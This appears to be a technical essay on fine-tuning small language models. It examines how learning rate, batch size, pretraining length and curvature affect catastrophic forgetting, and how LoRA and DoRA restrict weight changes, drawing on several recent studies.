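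The weights of a small language model are typically a few hundredths in size. A weight of 0.04 would change by between 0.4% and 4%, but such small changes can add up across a layer. A unit in SmolLM2-135M typically adds up 576 inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If the inputs have a size of about 1 and random signs, weights of 0.04 produce an output of about 0.04 × √576, or 0.96. If each weight then moves by 0.0016 in whichever direction raises the output for this input, the output changes by 0.0016 × 576, or 0.92, which is nearly as large as the original output. If the weights moved by the same amount in random directions, the output would change by only about 0.04.

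The same 156 updates can therefore change a model a lot or hardly at all, depending on how consistently the examples push the weights in one direction. Every example in a training set pushes towards the same answer format, but the arithmetic differs from problem to problem. This is probably one reason models learn a format within a few updates and learn to calculate much more slowly.

A declining learning rate can also hide undertraining. The training loss levels off as the rate approaches zero, even if the model still has much to learn, so SmolLM2-135M's plateau near 0.82 doesn't show that the model had reached its limit.

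Steps that are too large cause a different problem, because they can overshoot the minimum. If a single weight is at distance $x$ from its best value and the loss is $\tfrac{a}{2}x^2$, plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the distance to $(1-\eta a)\,x$. A rate of $1/a$ reaches the minimum in one step, but any rate above $2/a$ makes the distance grow with every update. AdamW limits the size of each step, so the distance doesn't keep growing like this, but the weight keeps jumping back and forth across the minimum. When millions of weights do so at once, the outputs of whole layers change by more than their original size, and the model loses what it learned in pretraining.

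### A grid of 1,008 runs

O'Neill and colleagues trained models for one epoch across a grid of learning rates and batch sizes, and every full fine-tuning run beat the untuned model. The models ranged from Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-32B and from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.1-8B. They used four learning rates for full fine-tuning, from 0.000003 to 0.0001, and five for LoRA, from 0.00003 to 0.003.

Of the 1,008 runs, 970 reached a lower validation loss than the untuned model. The other 38 were all LoRA runs at the highest learning rate, 0.003. The grid implies 144 runs at that rate, so about a quarter of them failed to beat the untuned model, including all 16 for Llama-3.1-8B. Another 24 LoRA runs, also all at the highest rate, beat the untuned model but finished well above their own lowest loss.

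The best learning rate was about 0.00003 for full fine-tuning and 0.001 for LoRA, with little change across model sizes. No full fine-tuning run failed, partly because none used a rate above 0.0001. But full fine-tuning was also more stable than LoRA when both used about three times their best rate, which is 0.0001 for full fine-tuning and 0.003 for LoRA.

At the other end of the grid, with a rate of 0.000003 and a batch size of 64, a run has only about 78 updates, and a weight can change by little more than 0.0001. Even those runs lowered the validation loss, so cautious settings seem to reduce the loss slightly rather than raise it above the baseline. Too little training could explain why SmolLM2-135M didn't improve, but it doesn't easily explain why the model got worse, if it really did. The smallest model in the grid is more than four times the size of SmolLM2-135M, so this comparison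 is only suggestive.

O'Neill and colleagues also fitted a rule for the best rate as a function of a model's width $h$, the number of values it uses to represent each token. For full fine-tuning of Qwen3 models, the rule comes to roughly

$$\eta^{*} \approx 0.000038 \left(\frac{2048}{h}\right)^{0.27}$$

For SmolLM2-135M, which has a width of 576, it gives a learning rate of about 0.00005, two and a half times the rate Nair and Tao used. The estimate is rough, because any exponent from 0 to 0.75 fits the data and no model in the grid was this narrow. Still, a sweep for the smallest models should probably start at 0.00002 and go up.

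The learning-rate schedule matters most when the rate is badly chosen. O'Neill and colleagues compared a cosine schedule with a constant rate in LoRA runs on Qwen3-8B. At 0.0001, a tenth of the best rate, the constant rate lowered the loss by 0.0175 nats more, presumably because it moved the weights further. At 0.001, the cosine schedule was better by 0.045 nats. At 0.003, runs with a constant rate finished with a loss 1.7 to 5.0 nats above that of their best checkpoint, which means their perplexity was more than five times as high.

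### From 20% to zero in Gemma-3-1B

Accuracy can collapse as suddenly as loss can rise. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, trained Gemma-3-1B on 100,000 mathematics problems with LoRA at rank 128. The table shows average accuracy on GSM8K and MATH over three runs for eight of the twelve learning rates they tried.

| Learning rate | Batch 16 | Batch 64 | Batch 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
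| 0.000011 | 9.8% | 6.9% | 5.7% |
| 0.000063 | 15.5% | 13.2% | 11.4% |
| 0.0002 | 20.0% | 17.5% | 15.9% |
| 0.00063 | 18.0% | 20.5% | 19.6% |
| 0.0011 | 11.7% | 19.8% | 20.3% |
| 0.002 | 1.5% | 13.3% | 17.0% |
| 0.0036 | 1.3% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.0063 | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

As the learning rate increases, accuracy peaks at about 20% for every batch size, then falls to between 0% and 1.5%. A model that scores 0% is no better than the untuned model, whatever the untuned model scored. Accuracy rises to its peak over more than a tenfold increase in the learning rate, but increasing the rate three to ten times beyond the peak is enough to cause the fall. When the best rate is unknown, guessing too low is therefore much safer than guessing too high.

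Batch size matters mainly because it changes the number of updates. One pass over 100,000 examples takes 6,250 updates in batches of 16 but only about 780 in batches of 128. The extra updates help at low learning rates, but at a rate of 0.002 they turn a working model into one that gets almost everything wrong.

At the low end, accuracy depends roughly on the learning rate multiplied by the square root of the number of updates. A rate of 0.00002 with batches of 16 scored 11.2%. Quadrupling the batch size quarters the number of updates, so doubling the rate keeps the product the same. Interpolating between Lee and colleagues' results for that combination also gives about 11.2%. One would expect this if much of each weight's movement is random and cancels out.

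The best learning rate changed differently with batch size in the two grids. In Lee and colleagues' runs, it rose by about 80% each time the batch size doubled. O'Neill and colleagues found a rise of about 17% in the smaller Qwen models and none in Llama. The two groups used different numbers of examples and different adapter settings, and one measured accuracy while the other measured loss, so neither figure is a dependable rule for a new dataset.

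When a study uses a single learning rate, a difference in settings can easily look like a difference in methods. At a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 16, the adapter method PiSSA scored 16.1%, five points more than ordinary LoRA. With the best rate for each, PiSSA scored 20.6% and LoRA 20.0%. Lee and colleagues link the difference to the curvature of the loss, the quantity $a$ in the single-weight example. In Qwen3-0.6B, the curvature at the start of training is about ten times higher for PiSSA than for LoRA, and PiSSA's best rate was about ten times lower. Of the 64 papers on LoRA variants they examined, 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate.

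The same mistake is possible when comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning, because their best rates differ so much. Li, Larson and Leach (2026), in *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss*, first fully fine-tuned TinyLlama at the rate they had used for LoRA, 0.0001. They halved the rate after seeing what they call "catastrophic memorization". Even then, the model reproduced 128 consecutive tokens from one training passage, while the longest match with LoRA was 10 tokens. O'Neill and colleagues had no failures at 0.0001, but they trained for at most about 310 updates. Judging from their training set, Li and colleagues trained for about 2,600, and the set contained 100 passages that each appeared ten times.

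### Lower rates and general ability

A learning rate can work well for the trained task and still harm the model's other abilities. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) fully fine-tuned three models with 3 or 4 billion weights on MedCalc, a set of about 10,000 medical calculations with worked solutions. They trained for 20 epochs in batches of 16 and kept the checkpoint that scored best on the medical task. They measured general ability as the average score on tests of mathematics, coding and following instructions, excluding any test on which the untuned model did poorly.

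| Model | MedCalc, rate 0.000001 | MedCalc, rate 0.000005 | General, rate 0.000001 | General, rate 0.000005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5% | 54.6% | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8% | 57.8% | 78.4% | 54.3% |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9% | 55.1% | 67.3% | 26.6% |

On average, raising the learning rate fivefold added 2.4 points on MedCalc but lowered general ability by 31 points. A researcher who tested only the medical task would have chosen the higher rate for two of the three models. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found a similar trade-off in Llama-3.1-8B, where higher rates could improve performance on the new task but substantially reduced it on earlier ones.

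Lin and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001, a twentieth of Nair and Tao's, but their runs had far more updates. Gemma3-4B reached its best medical score at around epoch 12, after some 7,500 updates. By then a weight could have moved by about 0.006, more than three times the limit in a single pass at Nair and Tao's settings. Whether a learning rate is small depends on the length of the run, and using this rate for a run of 156 updates would hardly train the model.

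Lin and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to prefer many small steps. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the loss on the new task by a fixed amount $\Delta$. Under their assumptions, the rise in loss on material the model already handled well is at most

$$k_1\,\Delta + k_2\,\Delta^2\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ now stands for the size of each step and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but not the first, so even a very low rate doesn't guarantee that nothing is lost. And because this is only an upper limit, it doesn't prove that large steps must do harm.

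In the same analysis, the largest safe step shrinks as the training answers contain more tokens to which the model assigns low probability. An answer that is only a label has few such tokens. This fits a second experiment, on matching shopping queries to products. When the training answers were only labels, a learning rate of 0.000005 worked about as well as 0.000001, but it did more damage when the answers included reasoning.

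Very low learning rates also hurt performance. When Lin and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B on mathematics, the best rate was 0.000005, and 0.0000005 limited its mathematics score. In a more extreme case, they ran LoRA at the same two rates as full fine-tuning, both at least 200 times below the best LoRA rate in O'Neill and colleagues' grid. LoRA averaged 18% and 27% on MedCalc, compared with 53% and 56% for full fine-tuning. Those figures are very weak evidence of what LoRA could have learned at a suitable rate.

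### What went wrong with BERT

Researchers had earlier disagreed about whether small datasets or bad settings cause fine-tuning to fail. The dispute concerned BERT, a 2018 model that classifies text and doesn't generate it. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the larger version, which has about 340 million weights, 2,100 times across four tasks. On each task they changed only the random seeds, which here also set the starting values of a new output layer. Scores varied widely, and some runs did no better than always giving the more common answer.

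In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2021) found that the gradients in BERT's lower layers shrank almost to zero early in the failed runs, and those layers practically stopped learning. The training loss stayed high, so the model couldn't have been memorising its examples. Researchers had tended to blame a lack of data or forgetting, because the failures were most frequent on small datasets such as RTE, which has about 2,500 training examples. Mosbach and her colleagues tested both explanations and rejected them.

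The optimiser's steps are independent of the gradient's size only while that size stays roughly constant. If gradients suddenly drop to a hundredth of their earlier size, $m$ follows within a few dozen updates, but $v$ retains the old, large values for thousands, so the step becomes far smaller than the learning rate. Three epochs on RTE in batches of 16 are only about 470 updates, too few for $v$ to adjust.

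Mosbach and colleagues also cut larger datasets to 1,000 examples. More runs failed, but most of the additional failures disappeared when they trained for as many updates as on the full data. The runs had too few updates because a smaller dataset gives fewer updates for the same number of epochs.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, traced part of the instability to BERT's original training code, which left out the optimiser's correction that turns $m$ and $v$ into $\hat m$ and $\hat v$. Without it, $m_1$ is a tenth of the first gradient and $\sqrt{v_1}$ is about a thirtieth of the gradient's size, so the first step is 3.2 times the intended one. If the gradient stays constant, this ratio peaks at about 6.6 around the twelfth update and is still 1.6 at the end of a three-epoch run on RTE. The largest steps therefore came at the start, when the new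 output layer was still random and its gradients were least informative.

Restoring the correction fixed many of the failures. Warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually from near zero, also keeps the early steps small. Mosbach and colleagues recommended using both, with a learning rate of 0.00002, warm-up over the first tenth of training, and 20 epochs instead of the usual three. Zhang and colleagues found that three epochs were often too few and that several methods invented to stabilise BERT helped much less once the optimiser was corrected.

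The advice to train for 20 epochs was meant to improve classification accuracy, and it doesn't transfer directly to models that generate text. For those models, 20 passes over a few thousand written answers would probably raise the validation loss considerably. Current software applies the bias correction by default, so a missing correction is unlikely to explain a failure today. But anyone who sees a small model fail on a small dataset should check the training loss before blaming overfitting.

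### Why several seeds are needed

Fixing the optimiser didn't remove all the variation between BERT runs. Mosbach and colleagues found that even successful runs with almost the same training loss differed in accuracy on new examples. Such variation can hide a small gain or loss.

Differences between seeds are much larger near the edge of instability. At a learning rate of 0.002 and a batch size of 128, Lee and colleagues' three DoRA runs on Gemma-3-1B averaged 12.9% with a standard deviation of 10.0. Two runs near 18.6% and one near 1.3% would produce those figures. If so, no run scored near the average, and a researcher who trained only one model would have reported either a success or a failure.

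If a quarter of runs fail at some setting, a single run misses the problem 75% of the time, five runs miss it 24% of the time, and ten runs 6%. Reporting every score, or at least the number of failed runs, also helps, because a mild decline in every run and a collapse in a few can give the same average. Reporting only the best seed would be worse, since the untuned model has no seeds to choose from. Dodge and colleagues showed how much a score can rise from trying more seeds alone.

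Training time is no reason to skip comparing learning rates on very small models. Feng and Yang's 30-epoch run on Shakespeare's sonnets took about 20 seconds, so testing four learning rates with five seeds each would have taken about seven minutes.

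## Overwriting what pretraining taught

General ability could fall so far in Lin and colleagues' medical runs because fine-tuning computes its loss only on the new examples. Most weights in a language model affect many abilities at once. If raising a weight makes the training answers more probable, the optimiser raises it, even if this makes ordinary prose less probable. During pretraining, a later batch would have contained ordinary prose, and its gradient would have pushed the weight back. A narrow dataset has no such batches to correct the change.

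A model can lose general abilities without overfitting. This can happen in a single pass over its examples, while its held-out loss on the new task is still falling.

### Distance and curvature

The damage depends on how far the weights move and on how sensitive the old abilities are to movement in that direction. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, express this with a second-order approximation. If $\theta$ stands for the pretrained weights and $\Delta$ for the total change that fine-tuning makes to them, the loss on pretraining text becomes

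$$L_{\text{pre}}(\theta+\Delta) \approx L_{\text{pre}}(\theta) + g^\top\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the pretraining loss at $\theta$, and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describe how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. Long pretraining leaves $g$ small, so the last term dominates, and the rise in loss is roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\Delta^\top H\,\Delta}{\|\Delta\|^2}$$

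where $\|\Delta\|$ is the distance moved and $\kappa$ is the curvature in that direction. Doubling the distance quadruples the damage. If one run raises the loss on general text by 0.05 nats, or perplexity by 5%, a run that goes four times as far in the same direction raises the loss by 0.8 nats and more than doubles perplexity.

The damage to pretrained knowledge depends on the direction the weights move as much as the distance. Suppose the pretraining loss has a curvature of 100 along one weight and 1 along another. Moving the first by 0.1 raises that loss by 0.5 nats, while moving the second by 0.1 raises it by 0.005. The new task's gradient does not indicate which weight has the higher curvature.

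Watts and colleagues tested the approximation on models with 60 million weights that they had pretrained themselves and then tuned on computer code. It was accurate at low fine-tuning rates. At higher rates it usually overestimated the damage, and the error grew with longer pretraining. The approximation is therefore more useful for explaining which changes are dangerous than for predicting the size of a severe loss.

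Two fine-tuning runs can also reach the same training loss while changing the model by different amounts. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fully fine-tuned four models with about 1 billion weights on a set of dialogues. At the same training loss, higher learning rates had changed the models' internal representations more, and the models scored lower on tests of general ability.

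Their measurements of single updates suggest why. As a step gets longer, the representations change in proportion, but the training loss falls less than proportionally. Suppose a step of size $s$ changes the representations by $s$ and lowers the loss by $s - s^2/2$. One step of size 1 lowers the loss by 0.5. Five steps of 0.2 make the same total change but lower the loss by 0.9, if each works equally well.

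### Wikipedia text after training on family puzzles

The most extreme forgetting comes from the CLUTRR experiment, which trained models on puzzles that chain 2 to 10 family relationships. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* reports WikiText-2 perplexity for eight models before and after this training.

| Model | Untuned | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | 24.4 | 24.9 | over 1,000 |
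| GPT-2 Medium, 355M | 18.0 | 18.4 | over 1,000 |
| GPT-2 Large, 774M | 15.6 | 15.7 | over 1,000 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5B | 14.2 | 14.5 | over 1,000 |
| Pythia 160M | 23.5 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Pythia 410M | 14.6 | 137.3 | over 1,000 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 10.7 | 20.7 | over 1,000 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 9.1 | 9.8 | over 1,000 |

The training was unusually destructive. The researchers used 1,000 puzzles for 20 epochs and computed the loss only on each puzzle's one-token answer, which was always one of 14 words such as "daughter" or "uncle". That loss does not penalise the model for predicting "daughter" after unrelated text. Their learning rate was 0.0002, twice the highest that O'Neill and colleagues tried for full fine-tuning. At that rate, 2,500 updates could move a weight by up to 0.5, more than ten times the typical size of a weight.

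Full fine-tuning destroyed the ability to predict ordinary text in both the largest and the smallest models, so size did not protect them adequately. Size may still have helped somewhat, but the researchers don't give exact perplexities above 1,000, so we can't tell. The fully tuned models' perplexities could be anywhere from slightly above 1,000 to more than 50,000, which is about what a GPT-2 model would have if it gave every token the same probability.

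With LoRA, the damage to Pythia shrinks steadily as the models get larger. Small models may forget more, but the training setup could also have contributed to this pattern. All the Pythia models were pretrained on about 300 billion tokens, which is roughly 1,900 tokens per weight for the smallest and 100 for the largest. They also shared one learning rate and one adapter rank. GPT-2 was almost undamaged at every size, probably because its adapters changed fewer of the matrices in each layer, as the researchers suggest.

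### English and Russian after training on Bashkir

Arabov and Khaybullina found severe forgetting with the more ordinary objective of predicting every token of a text. They fully fine-tuned three small models on Bashkir for three epochs, also at a learning rate of 0.0002, and measured perplexity on 200 English and 200 Russian texts. The results are averages over two seeds. The rises in loss, in nats per token, are calculated from the perplexities.

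| Model | English, before and after | Rise in loss | Russian, before and after | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2, 82M | 78.05 → 2,963 | 3.64 | 12.66 → 14.87 | 0.16 |
| GPT-2, 124M | 54.49 → 4,121 | 4.33 | 11.07 → 14.14 | 0.24 |
| GPT-2 medium, 355M | 39.58 → 1,505 | 3.64 | 9.11 → 14.45 | 0.46 |

Arabov and Khaybullina conclude that larger model size doesn't reduce forgetting in this range and that the change of language matters more. Their results support this, since loss on English rose by the same amount in the smallest and largest models, and loss on Russian rose most in the largest. The range is narrow, though, and DistilGPT2 differs from GPT-2 in more than size, because its developers trained it to imitate the original model.

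Russian suffered much less than English. It shares most of its alphabet with Bashkir, so training on Bashkir keeps Russian letters probable. The models had also learned little Russian that fine-tuning could overwrite. Untuned GPT-2 needed about 2 bits per byte on Russian text, or 4 bits per two-byte Cyrillic letter, which is little better than guessing from letter frequencies.

The models may not have lost their English, even though their perplexity on it rose into the thousands. When the tuned GPT-2 medium generated text, only 27% of its tokens were Bashkir, and most of the rest were English. Part of the rise may therefore come from a change in which language the models predict next. Perplexity can't distinguish this from lost knowledge, but briefly training the models on English again could, because perplexity would fall quickly in a model that still had the knowledge.

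### When longer pretraining makes tuning worse

Longer pretraining can improve a language model but make it perform worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tuned checkpoints from OLMo-1B's pretraining on dialogues to teach them to follow instructions. Before tuning, the checkpoints kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After tuning, the 3-trillion-token version scored over 2% worse on several standard tests than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about as well as the 1.5-trillion-token version. It was also up to 3% worse at following instructions.

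Springer and colleagues call this "catastrophic overtraining", though the difference is only 2 or 3%. They averaged three tuning runs per checkpoint, but all the checkpoints came from a single pretraining run. The percentages also compare tuned models with one another, so they don't show how far a tuned model fell below its untuned version.

#### Controlled runs on smaller models

The OLMo developers lowered the learning rate as pretraining went on, so the checkpoints differ in learning rate as well as in number of tokens. Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained their own models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, and lowered the rate to zero by the end of every run. For their main model, with 30 million weights, that range is about 130 to 4,300 tokens per weight.

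In one study, adding random noise of a fixed size to pretrained weights raised perplexity on web text more for models that had been pretrained longer. Fine-tuning on mathematics, code or question answering at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. Longer pretraining seems to make a model more sensitive to any change in its weights, whether the change is random or comes from fine-tuning.

Because of this sensitivity, perplexity after tuning follows a U-shaped curve as pretraining gets longer. The loss after tuning is the untuned model's loss plus the damage from tuning. Suppose that doubling the pretraining data lowers the untuned loss by 0.10 nats and increases the damage by 0.03, so the tuned model improves by 0.07. The next doubling might lower the untuned loss by 0.06 and increase the damage by 0.06, for no net change. A third might lower the untuned loss by 0.04 but increase the damage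 by 0.12, making the tuned model worse by 0.08 even though the untuned model is still improving. Higher learning rates during fine-tuning do more damage, so the curve turns upward after less pretraining.

For each checkpoint, Springer and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the best results on the new task, but this helped only in some cases. With enough pretraining, perplexity on web text still rose after fine-tuning on GSM8K, Python code, film reviews and RTE. Perplexity on the new task also eventually rose for RTE and for TREC, a set of questions to sort by type. A lower rate would have preserved more pretrained knowledge but left the model worse at the new task.

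Springer and colleagues also prove that this can happen in a simplified network with two linear layers, which learns the features of its pretraining task one at a time, strongest first. Suppose a feature has strength $a$ in the pretraining task and $b$ in the new one. Learning it lowers the pretraining loss by $a^2$. Fine-tuning then changes its strength from $a$ to $b$, which raises the pretraining loss by $(b-a)^2$. A feature that the network hasn't learned stays at zero during fine-tuning, so if $b$ is more than twice $a$, the tuned network is worse at the pretraining task than if it had never learned the feature. Longer pretraining adds weaker and weaker features, which fine-tuning can exaggerate most easily.

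#### Tokens per weight

Small models may be especially vulnerable because developers often pretrain them for so long. A common estimate is that pretraining uses computing power most efficiently at about 20 tokens per weight, but a small model that many people will use is worth training for much longer because it takes little computing power to run. SmolLM2-135M was pretrained on about 2 trillion tokens, or 15,000 per weight, compared with 2,500 per weight for OLMo-1B, which was pretrained on 3 trillion. If sensitivity depends on this ratio, the smallest model in Nair and Tao's study would be among the easiest to damage.

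Springer and colleagues saw no overtraining in 7-billion-weight OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but this doesn't show that size protects a model. Three trillion tokens is only about 430 per weight for these models, which would need about 17 trillion to match the ratio of the overtrained OLMo-1B.

### The learning rate in pretraining

Rofin and colleagues attribute overtraining to the falling learning rate during pretraining, not to the number of tokens alone. Gradient descent overshoots wherever the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, so a high learning rate $\eta$ keeps the model out of sharply curved regions. Cutting the rate to a tenth lets the weights settle where the curvature is up to ten times higher. By the second-order approximation, the same fine-tuning step then does up to ten times the damage. Researchers haven't established that language models trained with AdamW follow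 this rule exactly.

The best evidence comes from two models, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. Rofin and colleagues estimated curvature by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. The estimate stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply when the rate fell. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. If the number of tokens were the whole cause, forgetting should have grown throughout the constant phase. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that the falling rate caused the change.

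In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion weights, some at a constant learning rate after warm-up and others with a falling rate. They then fine-tuned each model at many learning rates. The table shows the constant-rate models' average scores, in points relative to the best falling schedule.

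| Model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B, with 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 | +0.7 |

The falling learning-rate schedules produced two to three times the curvature of a constant rate. Models pretrained at a constant rate were worse before tuning but better after it, as Rofin and colleagues' account predicts. But the gains are small, and the tests after tuning covered instruction-following as well as knowledge, so the scores measure more than forgetting.

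The number of tokens and the learning rate are hard to separate, even in Springer and colleagues' controlled runs. They lowered the rate to zero in every run, and the longer runs still produced more fragile models, so a falling rate can't easily explain the difference. But a longer run also makes more updates at low rates, which gives the weights more time to settle into sharply curved regions.

*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) studied stability rather than forgetting, testing how easily a small disturbance during fine-tuning sends a model towards a different solution. Longer pretraining didn't consistently improve stability in BERT models, and it sometimes reduced stability in OLMo models tuned on GSM8K. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2026) repeated the OLMo-1B experiment and again found that scores fell with longer pretraining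 when training switched abruptly to the new task. The decline was smaller when the transition was gradual or earlier data was mixed in. The damage therefore depends on how a model is tuned as well as how long it was pretrained.

### Whether small models run out of room

Nair and Tao attribute their size threshold to a shortage of weights. This is plausible because a model can store only a limited amount, which published estimates put at 2 to 4 bits per weight. A full model should lose old knowledge as it learns, even when the training method does everything possible to preserve it, so a model that forgets only under careless training still had room.

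Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, ran this test on a model with 6 million weights. They pretrained one version on 20 tokens per weight and another on 17,000, then tuned both on Spanish. To protect the models' English, they had each one generate text resembling its pretraining data and penalised any change in its predictions on that text. The briefly trained version improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained version lost some English with every improvement in Spanish.

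This is good evidence that a very small model can run out of capacity. But the model is about a twentieth the size of GPT-2, and a second language is far more to learn than a few thousand examples of one task. A larger model may have capacity to spare after similar pretraining. Marek and colleagues took Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which was pretrained on up to 9 trillion tokens (more than 7,000 per weight), and tuned it to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. The same kind of penalty almost eliminated forgetting. However, they measured forgetting by accuracy on three benchmarks, which could miss a small rise in loss.

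#### Separating size from training

Marek and colleagues also compared models of different sizes that they had pretrained to the same loss, and the larger ones forgot less. A larger model reaches a given loss with fewer tokens, so the models differed in length of pretraining as well as size. Among models with 6 million weights and the same pretraining loss, those with a higher learning rate in pretraining and a lower one in fine-tuning forgot less, although all reached the same loss on Spanish.

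The strongest evidence against limited capacity as the main cause of forgetting comes from models of equal size. Watts and colleagues pretrained a 60-million-parameter model twice on the same 192 billion tokens, once with AdamW and once with Sharpness-Aware Minimization (SAM). SAM computes each gradient after nudging the weights in the direction that most increases the loss, which favors weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. They then tuned both versions to the same loss on computer code. The loss on general text rose by 0.5 nats in the AdamW version and by only 0.1 in the SAM version.

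Both versions had about 3,200 tokens per weight and similar pretraining losses, so they probably had similar amounts of spare room, but their curvature in the direction of fine-tuning differed. The SAM models also forgot less when Watts and colleagues compared models with exactly the same pretraining loss, so SAM probably didn't help simply by learning less. Three of the researchers had also worked on the overtraining paper, so these results don't independently confirm it, but they do narrow down the cause.

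SAM also helped a larger model, OLMo-2-1B, which had already been pretrained on 4 trillion tokens. Watts and colleagues continued its pretraining for another 50 billion tokens, using either SAM or the developers' original recipe. After tuning on mathematics, the SAM version's average benchmark score fell 31% less than the other version's. SAM gave no such benefit after tuning on text about music, and the researchers don't know why.

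A fair test of how model size affects forgetting would compare models with the same number of tokens per weight and the same pretraining schedule, each tuned at the best learning rate for its size. Watts and colleagues come close, with models of 20, 60 and 150 million weights that all had about 800 tokens per weight, but they used them to compare pretraining methods, not to measure the effect of size.

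#### How much room a small dataset needs

A rough calculation suggests that limited capacity is unlikely to be the cause of overwriting on these datasets. At 2 to 4 bits per weight, SmolLM2-135M can store 270 to 540 million bits. If its loss before tuning averages 1 nat (1.44 bits) per token on the roughly 2.5 million tokens of Nair and Tao's mathematics problems, memorising every problem word for word would take about 3.6 million bits, or roughly 1% of that capacity. Memorising Shakespeare's sonnets would take less than 0.1% of GPT-2's capacity.

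Even a full model would therefore have to lose only about 1% of what it had stored. But gradient descent changes whichever weights lower the new loss fastest, however valuable the knowledge they store, so it can damage far more knowledge than has to be replaced.

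## Low-rank adapters as a remedy

LoRA restricts the changes gradient descent can make, so it might prevent some of this damage. Nair and Tao recommend adapters as the default for small models partly for that reason. LoRA usually preserves more of a model's general ability than full fine-tuning, but the restriction is looser than they suggest, and on some tasks it greatly reduces accuracy.

### How LoRA changes a weight matrix

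A language model consists mostly of large matrices of weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving each pretrained matrix $W_0$ fixed and adding the product of two much smaller matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where $r$ is the rank. In GPT-2, a 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 weights. At rank 8, $B$ and $A$ have 6,144 entries each, so LoRA trains 12,288 numbers, about 2% as many.

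The matrix $A$ maps the 768 input values to eight, and $B$ maps those eight to 768 outputs. All 589,824 entries of $W$ can still change, but the changes affect the output only through eight features of the input.

Training starts with small random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$. The product is then zero, so the model begins exactly as pretraining left it. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$, the gradients for the two small matrices are

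$$\nabla_B L = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,G A^\top, \qquad \nabla_A L = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^\top G$$

Since $B$ starts at zero, the gradient of $A$ is zero at first, and the first update changes only $B$. From the second update on, both matrices change. If both started at zero, neither would ever change.

The constant $\alpha$ sets the scale of the change. Hu and colleagues divide it by $r$ to reduce the need to retune other settings when the rank changes. They note that tuning $\alpha$ has roughly the same effect as tuning the learning rate.

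Nair and Tao used $\alpha = 32$ and $r = 8$, so the product of the adapter matrices is multiplied by 4. AdamW's first full-sized step moves each entry of $B$ by the learning rate $\eta$. If the entries of $A$ are about 0.02 in size, each entry of $W$ moves by about $4 \times \sqrt{8} \times 0.02\,\eta$, or $0.23\,\eta$. Full fine-tuning would move it by $\eta$, and this difference is one reason LoRA needs a higher learning rate. But Nair and Tao used a rate ten times as high for LoRA, so by this estimate its first step moved the weights more than twice as far as full fine-tuning did.

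After training, a developer can add the scaled product to $W_0$ and run the model without extra computation. LoRA also reduces the memory needed for training. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut it from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. GPT-2's 124 million weights, their gradients and AdamW's two averages take only about 2 gigabytes, so there is little to save. LoRA doesn't reliably save time on small models either. Nair and Tao's LoRA run on Qwen2.5-0.5B took almost twice as long as full fine-tuning, and Feng and Yang saw no speed-up on GPT-2. The main reason to use LoRA on small models is therefore the quality of the results.

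#### DoRA and prefix tuning

DoRA, the variant that Nair and Tao also tested, separates the length of each column of the matrix from its direction:

$$W = m\,\frac{W_0 + \Delta V}{\lVert W_0 + \Delta V\rVert_c}$$

DoRA adds a LoRA product $\Delta V$ to the weight matrix, divides each column of the result by its own length, and multiplies it by a trainable length from the list $m$. For a 768 by 768 matrix, $m$ adds 768 numbers. If a column is (3, 4), its length is 5, and DoRA can double the column by changing one number in $m$ from 5 to 10. LoRA needs a product $BA$ that adds exactly (3, 4) to that column.

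Nair and Tao argue that this suits mathematics, where a model may need to strengthen a feature without altering it. On GSM8K, LoRA scored higher than DoRA with two of the five models they tested, and DoRA led by one question with Qwen2.5-0.5B, though they write that DoRA consistently beats LoRA.

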